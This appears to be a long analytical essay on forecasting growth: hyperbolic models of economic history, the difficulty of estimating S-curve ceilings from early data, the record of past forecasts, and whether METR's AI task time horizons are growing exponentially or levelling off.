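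Garfinkel answered that the sources of growth differed too much between eras for one equation to describe them all. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, which nomadic people could not. Industrial economies had fossil fuels and organised research. He also attributed part of the growth after 1500 to the one-time arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas. By the end, he rated a noisy hyperbola and a one-off step as about equally plausible.

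Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy. This is the case b = 1 in a model where the growth rate is proportional to size raised to the power b, but any positive b makes output infinite in a finite time. The objection is mathematically fair, but it doesn't make the figures for ancient times more reliable.

Garfinkel's critique weakens the argument that infinity is the natural continuation of ten thousand years of history. It weakens the case for a growth-mode singularity less, because a one-off step is a growth-mode shift, and another could happen. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in *A note on historical economic growth*. Christiano's forecast of another acceleration was "maybe, maybe not", and he said accepting all of Garfinkel's arguments would not change it.

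### Two readings of the slowdown

Growth in world output slowed after the 1960s, though less than population growth did. In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, Scott Alexander describes how economic doubling times shortened for most of history, until about 1960. Had the trend continued, output would have become infinite in the early twenty-first century. The break could mean that growth has reached its natural limit, or that the process behind the acceleration lost a part that machines could replace.

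The case for a limit starts with the growth record since 1960. World output has doubled about three times since then, which with b at 0.55 should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the rate fell. The richest countries show no acceleration over a much longer period. According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a period that includes the arrival of electrification, computers and the Internet. Fast growth in countries such as China is largely a matter of catching up with richer ones, so it will end once they do. Ideas also seem to be getting harder to find, since each unit of research spending yields less than it used to. With population also due to stop growing soon, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less.

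This would be a limit on the growth rate, not on output. At 2.5% a year, the economy would still be more than seven times as large in 2100 as in 2019. The figures since 1960 do not show output approaching an upper limit.

According to the broken-link argument, growth sped up because of a feedback loop. More output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough, so a larger population improves technology for all its members. From the 1960s, population growth slowed as incomes rose, which broke the link from higher output to faster population growth.

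A simplified version of the economists' models shows what follows. Let A stand for the level of technology and L for the number of people producing ideas:

A′/A = cL/A^φ

The constant c measures how productive they are, and φ, which is above zero, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose better technology supports more people, so L grows in proportion to Aᵖ. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to A^(p − φ). If p is greater than φ, growth is hyperbolic. If L stops growing, p is zero and progress slows down. So with the same value of φ, progress can accelerate while the population grows and slow down once it stops growing, even though technology is far from a ceiling.

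If AI let machines do the work of people, including research, L would grow with output again, because people can build more machines whenever output rises. Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, finds that standard growth models typically give explosive growth once capital can substitute very well for labour. This could happen even if ideas did not become easier to find, as long as the number of workers rose faster than the difficulty of finding them.

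But p might not exceed φ. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that explosive models rest on a knife edge, since growth stays finite with slightly diminishing returns and runs to infinity with slightly increasing ones. Garfinkel found a similar problem in Kremer's model, which may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data. The objection counts against confidence in steady exponential growth as well as explosive growth, because steady growth requires p to equal φ exactly, which is an even narrower condition. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate.

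American history also fits poorly with the broken-link explanation. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed. If progress depended so directly on the number of people, growth in output per person should have slowed too. A defender can answer that Americans use ideas from the whole world, and that a rising share of people went into research while population growth slowed. That share cannot rise forever, so growth in output per person should eventually slow as well, unless machines take over the research.

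Both readings therefore fit the past sixty years, and both lead to slow growth if people keep doing most of the work. They differ over what happens once machines can replace workers, and the historical data include no period when this happened. The slowdown in population growth shows that a hyperbolic trend can fail decades before the date when it would reach infinity, for a reason that did not appear in the previous two thousand years of figures. But it is limited evidence about machines, since population growth slowed because parents wanted fewer children, and nothing comparable limits how many machines people will want.

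Roodman's forecast can be tested before his median date. The trend line in his plainer account reaches $500 trillion (in 1990 dollars) in 2037, nearly seven times 2019 output. Growth of 2.5% a year from 2019 would give about $115 trillion. If output in 2037 is near the lower figure, Roodman's dates will be wrong, but the broken-link reading could still be right if machines cannot yet do most human work. If they can, and growth has stayed at 2.5%, that reading will be hard to defend.

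## Whether early data can locate the ceiling

The earlier population figures showed no sign of the coming slowdown. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to a still-rising trend hopes to find the ceiling in the data before growth reaches it.

### Why early points barely constrain K

A logistic curve's proportional growth rate, r(1 − x/K), falls in a straight line as x rises, reaching zero at the ceiling, K. Early data cover only a short stretch at the start of that line, so the forecaster has to extend it to zero to estimate the ceiling.

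A quantity at level 1 with r = 3% a year grows at 2.970% a year if its ceiling is 100 and at 2.997% if its ceiling is 1,000. The two growth rates differ by less than 1%. The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same data, and an r of 3.027% with a ceiling of 100 also gives 2.997%.

The curve itself shows the same problem. Well before its inflection point, at date t₀, a logistic is almost exactly

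x = Ke^(r(t − t₀))

Making the ceiling ten times as high and moving the inflection point 3.3 doubling times later produces the same early curve. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate, but not the ceiling K and the inflection time t₀ separately.

The next table shows how uncertainty about the ceiling shrinks as growth proceeds. In this example, the true ceiling is 100, the forecaster knows r exactly, and the measured growth rate has a margin of error of ±10% of r.

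| Level reached | True growth rate as a share of r | Ceilings that fit the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 9 or more |
| 10 | 0.90 | 50 or more |
| 25 | 0.75 | 71 to 167 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 83 to 125 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 88 to 115 |

In the first two rows, the data give a lower limit for the ceiling but no upper limit, so they are compatible with no ceiling. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports the same result for simulated spheroids (small balls of cells). Twenty-two measurements from the first five days of growth established nothing about the maximum size except that it exceeded the sizes already observed.

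### Fits to simulated data

Simulations make it possible to compare a fitted ceiling with the true one. The blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes an experiment with a true ceiling of 1 and sixteen noisy points per fit. The fitting program failed to find an answer when the points reached only 12% of the ceiling, and also when they reached the inflection point. With points up to 88% of the ceiling, a thousand repetitions gave fitted ceilings between 0.83 and 1.70. With points up to 95%, the range was 0.90 to 1.18.

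The typical noise in this experiment was 5% of the ceiling, much larger than the first points, which lay below 1%. But more early data would not have solved the problem. A reader of the post fitted 10,000 points from the left tail and got the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling and midpoint were still poorly determined. When someone refits a curve after each new noisy point, the estimate can stay wrong through the steep middle section and settle only once the points begin to flatten.

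Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, tested a generalised logistic curve, which epidemiologists fit to outbreaks. They simulated 500 outbreaks for each setting, fitted the model to the first 20 days, then the first 30, and so on up to 90, and calculated how wide a range of values each parameter could take. The final size of the outbreak, K, was the least certain of the three parameters. In the noisier simulations, its uncertainty sometimes grew as the outbreak began to slow, then dropped sharply once the data included days after the peak.

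The most detailed error estimates come from Modis (1994), a defender of S-curves. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* reports on about 35,000 fits to simulated data that he ran with the mathematician Alain Debecker. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling should be below 20% with 90% confidence. This agrees reasonably well with the level 50 row in the table above.

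Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, added that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he tried several weightings of the data and kept the fit with the highest ceiling, "within reason". Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he pointed out that this was within the expected error.

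These error estimates assume that growth follows a single logistic curve. In a 2012 chapter, Modis fitted one to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also described the curve as 23% complete, which is inconsistent with that ceiling, because six billion people would be 23% of 26 billion but only 0.3% of 1,750 billion. Either ceiling is more than twice the peak that the UN now projects. When Modis fitted only the years from 1900 to 2009, he got a quite different curve, which flattens during this century.

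### A slowdown that has not started yet

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three perfectly accurate points would determine it. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that noise is therefore not the main difficulty. A forecaster has to know how growth will slow as well as when, and whatever eventually slows it may have no effect on the early data.

He illustrates this with five curves that start at the same level and slope but end up far apart. The first is a standard logistic, the second slows earlier, and the third slows later. The fourth grows exponentially until a constraint suddenly slows it, and the fifth keeps growing exponentially. No one could distinguish the fourth from the fifth before that constraint takes effect, even with perfect measurements.

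The first users of a new technology may be enthusiasts, while later users are more cautious people who may learn about it in other ways and want different things from it. In that case, sales to enthusiasts contain no information about how many cautious people will eventually buy. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), the paper version of Armstrong's argument, concludes that S-curves often fit past data impressively but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point.

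An epidemic can test whether early data locate the ceiling, because its turning point comes within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of COVID-19 to the number of active cases in Spain up to 29 March 2020. The model allowed for people entering and leaving lockdown. It matched the past data well, and the curve was already bending, yet the range of forecasts included both a peak and continued exponential growth. They estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak.

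The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the later peak doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but it does show how little could be learned from the bend. In the model, a bend could be the start of a decline or only a shift from fast to slower exponential growth. Even when Castro and colleagues fitted the model to error-free artificial data, the forecasts varied widely.

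Estimates improve quickly once the turning point has passed. In the second wave of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the turning point came on 24 May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reports that the estimate from data up to 25 May was 223 total cases, with an error range of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and from 2 June it stayed close to 249, just outside the first range. The estimate settled after about a week of extra data, but by then most of the growth a forecaster would have wanted to predict had already happened.

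### The "knee" argument

An argument by Modis would locate the ceiling before the inflection point. Kurzweil says that many technologies are now approaching the "knee" of their exponential curves, where growth seems to take off. Modis infers that such technologies can grow only about 7 to 14 times further, too little for a singularity.

The lower figure comes from the gap between a logistic and its matching exponential. When the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, the gap is 15%, which Modis thinks most people would regard as visible. The ceiling is then between seven and eight times the current level (1/0.13).

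If a trend has not visibly bent, however, this calculation gives only a minimum for the ceiling. When the gap between the exponential and the logistic is still below 15%, the logistic has reached less than 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling is therefore more than seven times the current level, but it could be a million times that level. Modis writes of "at least a 7-fold increase".

Modis argues separately for the maximum of 14. He grants that an exponential has no real knee, because the apparent one moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. He redefines the knee as the point when growth begins to seriously affect society, and argues that this cannot come much before 10% of the ceiling, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling that is below a tenth of the tree's final height. His lowest example is American oil. By the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport,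 cumulative oil production was about 7% of the ceiling in his fit, so the ceiling was about 14 times the total at that point.

Transistors contradict this rule. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1995, when Intel's Pentium Pro had 5.5 million transistors. Apple's 2021 M1 Max has more than ten thousand times as many. A technology's impact depends on what people can do with it now, and we have no reason to expect that to show how much further it can improve. Modis did put the transistor's knee at about 12.5% of its ceiling, but only by assuming that three more doublings remained.

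More formal definitions of a knee don't help either, because they all require fitting a logistic first, which means estimating the ceiling. Levinson's *The ‘b’s’ Knees* compares several rules for dividing a logistic into stages and shows that each amounts to choosing a fixed percentage of the ceiling. Rapid growth begins at 10% of the ceiling by one common convention, at 11.92% if the rule uses the tangent at the inflection point, and at 21.13% if it uses the curve's third derivative. A forecaster at the knee would therefore expect the ceiling to be 10, 8.4 or 4.7 times the current level, depending on the rule.

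### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters have sometimes expected growth to level off too soon and sometimes extended it too far. The table lists cases whose outcomes are clear enough to compare.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS as a share of US deaths, from data to 1988 | Levels off at 2.3% | Close, until deaths fell after 1995 |
| US output from 2013 | Growth slows steadily | About 7% above the S-curve by 2024 |
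| Transistors per chip, from 2012 | Ceiling of 25 billion at most | 57 billion by 2021 |
| Internet use outside the US and EU | Levels off at 33% of people | Over 60% by 2022 |
| Microsoft's revenue, from 2007 | About to peak | More than tripled by 2025, after inflation |
| Solar installations | Level off within a year or so | Roughly tenfold growth from 2015 to 2024 |
| Total US oil production, from 1951 | Stays exponential | About half the exponential by the early 1970s |
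| AIDS deaths, from the 1980s | Stay exponential | Levelled off by 1995 |
| Processor clock speed, from 2004 | Stays exponential | About a ninetieth of the exponential by 2018 |

Modis's most successful forecast was for AIDS. In the 1980s, deaths were rising exponentially, and some people feared for the survival of the human species. Modis fitted a logistic to the figures up to 1988 and expected the disease's share of deaths to level off in the 1990s, as it did. By 1988 AIDS was already causing nearly 1% of US deaths, so the data covered at least a third of the curve. He later found that revisions had changed some of the old figures by up to 80%, so the forecast may have succeeded partly by luck. Better treatment reduced deaths soon after the plateau began, so nobody could see whether it would have lasted.

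A logistic fitted past US output much better than an exponential did, but its forecast was only slightly better. Modis found that the logistic fitted about three times as well, by chi-squared, and put its midpoint at about 2013. A logistic with that midpoint, drawn through the actual levels of 1929 and 2013, implies growth of 22% between 2013 and 2024. An exponential through the same two levels implies 42%. Output grew by about 31%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so the logistic's figure for 2024 was 7% too low and the exponential's was 9% too high.

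The internet forecast was further off. Modis thought that use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and that in the rest of the world outside the European Union it would rise from 18% to 33% in ten years. He expected another wave of growth, but only after about a decade of slow progress. The number of users worldwide in fact more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, to about 5.3 billion, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Even if everyone in the US and EU was online, more than 60% of people elsewhere must have been too. In the US, the share passed 90%.

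The choice of quantity can greatly change a forecast, as it does for Microsoft. An S-curve fitted to yearly revenue implies that revenue levels off, whereas one fitted to total revenue since the company's founding implies that yearly revenue peaks and falls toward zero. In 2007 Modis preferred the second and thought Microsoft might be halfway through its growth, unless it changed so much that it became in effect a different "species". Its later expansion into cloud computing could count as such a change. But if a forecaster can call any new source of growth a new species, no amount of later growth can show that the original ceiling was wrong.

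The solar forecasts in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay come from A. E. Hoekstra's comparison of successive projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report. Each projection flattened almost at once. The agency presents them as scenarios based on government policies rather than as predictions, and it did not fit S-curves to the data. The projections still show what happens when a forecast assumes that growth will level off early.

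The United Nations made a similar error in countries where birth rates were falling. It repeatedly projected that the fall would soon slow, and the rates kept dropping. Alexander notes that the decline may recently have ended in South Korea but was continuing in Colombia and Chile. As with solar power, the forecasters were right that the trend could not last forever, but they could not work out from this when it would end.

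Clock speed is the clearest example of a failed exponential forecast. Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 115-fold increase. Another fourteen years at that pace would have given about 440 gigahertz in 2018, but the actual figure was about 5. Heat had become the limit, so engineers put several processors on one chip. Total computing power therefore kept growing while clock speed, one of its main components, levelled off.

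These cases can't show which error is more common, because they aren't a random sample. Alexander chose examples to embarrass people who expect a levelling-off, and several of the others come from one prolific forecaster. Both errors get worse with time, because the gap keeps widening between a growing trend and a ceiling set too low, or between an exponential forecast and a quantity that has stopped growing.

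Even while growth stays exponential, small errors in its estimated rate accumulate. *Trying to fit exponential data* points out that the uncertainty of such a forecast grows exponentially. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 spans thirty doublings. Over that span, a 5% error in the growth rate changes the final level by a factor of 2.8, but changes the date of reaching a given level by only about one and a half doubling times.

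### What does help

A forecaster can estimate the ceiling better with information from outside the curve. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* gives an example from the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. Case numbers were enough to estimate the final size only when they extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread the disease, and they become scarce from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. When the model used an assumed turning point close to the real one, it gave nearly the same final size as it did with the complete data.

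Knowing the limit on some necessary resource helps even more. Modis says a logistic needs something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, although he also accepts a good fit over a large part of the curve as evidence. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than the population contains. Armstrong adds that the number of people each case infects at the start, R₀, gives a better estimate. In a population that mixes freely, infections begin to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of people is immune, which is two thirds if R₀ is 3.

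For internet use, the obvious limit of 100% of the population would have been a better guide than the fitted ceilings of 72% and 33%. But such a limit is only an upper bound, and growth may stop well below it, as the airspeed record did when nobody wanted to pay for faster aircraft. Kurzweil's physical limits on computation likewise show how far growth could go, but not whether money, energy or demand will run out first.

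The other main help is data from past the inflection point, but these can locate only the ceiling of the process that produced them. In Modis's fit to American oil, cumulative production reached 7% of its ceiling in the early 1930s and 20% in 1951. A logistic curve through those two points has its midpoint in the early 1970s and passes 90% of the ceiling by 2012. On that curve, yearly production should have roughly halved between 2012 and 2024. It instead doubled, from 6.5 to 13.2 million barrels a day according to the Energy Information Administration, because hydraulic fracturing had opened up oil that earlier methods could not extract.

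When nothing is known about the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. A twenty-year-old trend would have a one in five chance of ending within five years and an even chance of lasting another twenty. The rule assumes that the forecaster is looking at a random moment in the trend's life, which is doubtful if people mostly start to ask about a trend once it has become spectacular. It also gives odds only on how long growth will continue and does not locate the ceiling.

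## The same dispute over measured AI capability

The newest version of the S-curve dispute concerns the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025. Time horizons have risen along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. In February 2026 three researchers argued that an S-curve fits the data better, and the next models soon provided a test of that curve.

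Most AI tests report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which has to level off as it nears 100, however fast the systems improve. The length of the tasks a system can complete has no such limit, so measuring it can show whether progress is exponential.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks that a program can mark as solved or failed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its regularly updated results page, describes the procedure. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. An AI system makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

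p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the system should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, but it describes one system's performance on tasks of different lengths and involves no assumption about growth over time.

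GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system has a 50% chance of solving every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the system works unattended for two hours.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which means the horizon grows exponentially. For 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days. After METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for the whole period was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

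The faster recent growth partly reflects the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The new set includes 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

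Estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

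METR published a new set of evaluations in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in the update and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, close to METR's 131 days for models since 2023.

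The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. This would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and at a doubling time of 131 days, it would shift the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months.

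### The plateau of February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing. The logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

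A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR measured a time horizon of 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives 103 minutes on 6 June, the inflection date, so the ceiling is about 206 minutes.

Comparing the two squared errors is unfair because METR fitted its curve by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes. Suppose a curve predicts four minutes for a model whose horizon is two minutes, and 155 minutes for a model whose horizon is 173. The errors in minutes are 2 and 18, so the second counts 81 times as much when squared. In logarithms, the first error is one doubling and the second is only 0.16 of a doubling, so the first counts about 40 times as much when squared. Fitting in minutes therefore gives nearly all the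 weight to the newest models, which have the fewest data points and the largest measurement errors.

Early models have little effect on a logistic curve fitted by squared error in minutes. For example, a curve with its inflection on 6 June 2025 and a ceiling of 206 minutes, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score, gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about four seconds. METR measured 5.4 minutes, about 90 times as long. This error adds less than 2 square minutes to the mean squared error over 15 models, but on a logarithmic scale it would be one of the largest in the fit.

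Measuring error in minutes suits a forecaster who cares about absolute errors in the next few scores, while measuring it in logarithms suits one who wants to know whether the percentage growth rate has changed. The claim that growth is no longer exponential is about the growth rate, so testing it requires the logarithmic comparison. Refitting METR's exponential in minutes could only lower its error from 340. The logistic would still fit at least as well, because an exponential is a logistic without a ceiling, but the gap would be smaller.

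Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### What later models scored

The table compares METR's measurements with the reconstructed logistic. All horizons are in minutes unless marked.

| Model and release date | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks | Logistic with a ceiling of 206 |
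|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 4 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 55 |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 77 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 134 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 | – | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 174 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | – | about 360 | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | – | about 720 | 189 |

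METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper by Ge and colleagues. The model's score of 289 minutes on the old tasks was above the ceiling, but its range of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to rule the ceiling out. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper. Even if the new tasks are easier and the ceiling should be raised by 55%, the largest increase any model's score received from the switch, it would be about 320 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's score.

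Projections from METR's seven-month doubling trend were also too low. A doubling time of 196 days, starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, gives a time horizon of less than four hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The measured horizon had grown faster than the exponential trend, while the S-curve had predicted slower growth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share. Growth would still be exponential after that slowdown.

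### Hyperbolic fits to the same data

Scale mattered just as much in an online exchange about whether METR's horizons were heading for infinity. One analyst fitted a hyperbola (b = ½ in the earlier notation for hyperbolic growth) to data up to GPT-5. An exponential fit had about six times the total squared error, which seemed to favour a singularity in the near future.

Another analyst then read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, but measured both curves' errors on the horizons. When both curves were fitted to the horizons, the exponential had half the hyperbola's error, and when both were fitted to the logarithms, the hyperbola did far worse. The first analyst accepted the correction.

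Refitting the exponential cut its error to a twelfth. Ge and colleagues' logistic curve had a smaller error than METR's exponential by about the same factor, so a gap this large can come mostly from the fitting method. In the same exchange, a double exponential fit the past data about as well as a plain exponential, and an S-curve had a smaller error than either, partly because it had an extra parameter. Although the three curves were similar over the past data, their forecasts were completely different.

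METR prefers the exponential to a straight line or a hyperbola because it found that both fitted much worse for models up to March 2025. It rejects the logistic because it sees no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling, a familiar problem when fitting S-curves to early points.

Unlike world population, an AI system's time horizon could become infinite. This would happen if the system succeeded on more than half of the tasks at every length, because no length would then mark its 50% point. A system of finite ability could do this if it were as persistent on long tasks as on short ones. A hyperbola that ran to infinity could therefore accurately describe the time horizon without implying infinite intelligence.

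### Multiplying S-curves

Ge and colleagues also built a second model, which gives a reason for growth to stop. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do after ordinary training, and "reasoning" is its skill at working through a problem step by step, which companies began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each follows a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much they contribute. For models without reasoning, the bracket equals 1. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. On this account, base ability was levelling off just as reasoning took over, so the total looked like one unbroken exponential.

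A theorem in the paper describes what happens when k technologies multiply together. Let σ be a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and let the inflection points come at times α, 2α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for f, and the pattern behind them comes from the growth rate of f. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. The growth rate of σ is 1 − σ, which is close to 1 well before the inflection point and close to 0 well after it, so the growth rate of f is roughly the number of technologies that have not yet matured.

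At first all k are immature, and f grows like e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, the growth rate falls by about 1 with each technology that matures, and approximately

f(x) ≈ exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²]

On a logarithmic scale, this is an arch that flattens toward its top. After the last inflection point, f stays between ¼ and 1. With three technologies and α = 4, the growth rate falls from about 3 at time 0 to about 2 at time 6, 1 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14.

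In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, but in METR's data it rose, with a shorter doubling time after 2023 than before. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning is absent until late 2024 and then multiplies the total. The theorem leaves out that late arrival. By fixing k, it assumes that the supply of new technologies ends, and it shows how growth then ends too. If new technologies kept arriving at regular intervals and each multiplied the total by the same factor, growth would stay exponential, as in Kurzweil's chain of technologies. Ge and colleagues say that their model assumes the supply ends, and they leave it to people with domain knowledge to judge whether another breakthrough will come.

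The fit also supports the model less strongly than it appears to. The mean squared error was 204 with logistic curves for base and reasoning, and 2,875 with exponentials in their place. Ge and colleagues took the difference as a sign that S-curves were more plausible. But the exponential version includes METR's own curve as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, and that curve has an error of 340. The fitting program produced a different curve because it maximised the likelihood of success and failure on individual tasks rather than minimising the error in minutes. The error in minutes is therefore weak evidence of which version would score better on likelihood.

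Until about July 2026, the second model's projection was similar to METR's exponential. Extending the trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at the seven-month doubling rate gives a time horizon of roughly six and a half hours by then, but Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 12 hours five months earlier. The second model's early projection was therefore also too low, but its main prediction is a plateau after mid-2026, and METR's old tasks were too short to measure that period well.

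### How long to expect the trend to last

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander lists S-curve forecasts that predicted a slowdown too soon, starting with the February paper. For predicting AI progress when nobody trusts a model of its causes, he uses Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. He dates rapid scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and gives a 22% chance that it will end within another two years.

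The rule treats u, the fraction of the trend's life that has already passed, as equally likely to take any value. A seven-year-old trend ends within two more years if u is greater than 7/9, so the chance is

1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

Alexander says the trend should continue for seven years "on average", but the mean of this Pareto distribution is infinite, so seven years can only be the median.

He admits he does not know what the Pareto assumption means for AI, and the result depends on that assumption. If people mostly ask about trends that are already spectacular, so that the chance of asking rises in proportion to u, the probability becomes 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. If people mostly ask about young trends, the probability can be lower, such as 12% with an exponent of ½ instead of 2.

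The starting date affects the estimate even more. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened markedly around the start of 2024. If that counts as a change, the present trend was about 2.4 years old when he wrote in May 2026, and by his rule its chance of ending within two years was 2/4.4, or 45%. The 22% applies to the slower, longer trend of rising capability in general.

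The rule also doesn't specify what replaces a trend when it ends. A four-month doubling time could return to seven months, shorten further or give way to a plateau. Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof to people who expect AI to stop short of a given level. He argues that they should either describe the process that will stop it or explain why the default should be shorter. That is a reasonable demand on people who forecast an early plateau, but a 22% or 45% chance that the trend will change within two years is also too high to ignore when extending the line.

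### Whether equal multiples mean equal gains

All these fits assume that a tenfold longer horizon represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, the kind of statistics that examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions together. In their first model, the odds of success on a task of length t depend on the system's ability, a, and on a difficulty function, f:

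ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − βf(log t)

METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line, so that each doubling of length adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let f bend and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elsewhere f was close to straight. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's approach did, mainly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, around the level of GPT-4.

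A bend in f can produce a bend in the trend. At the horizon the odds are even, so a = βf(log h). If ability rises by a′ a year, then

growth rate of the horizon = a′ / [β × slope of f at log h]

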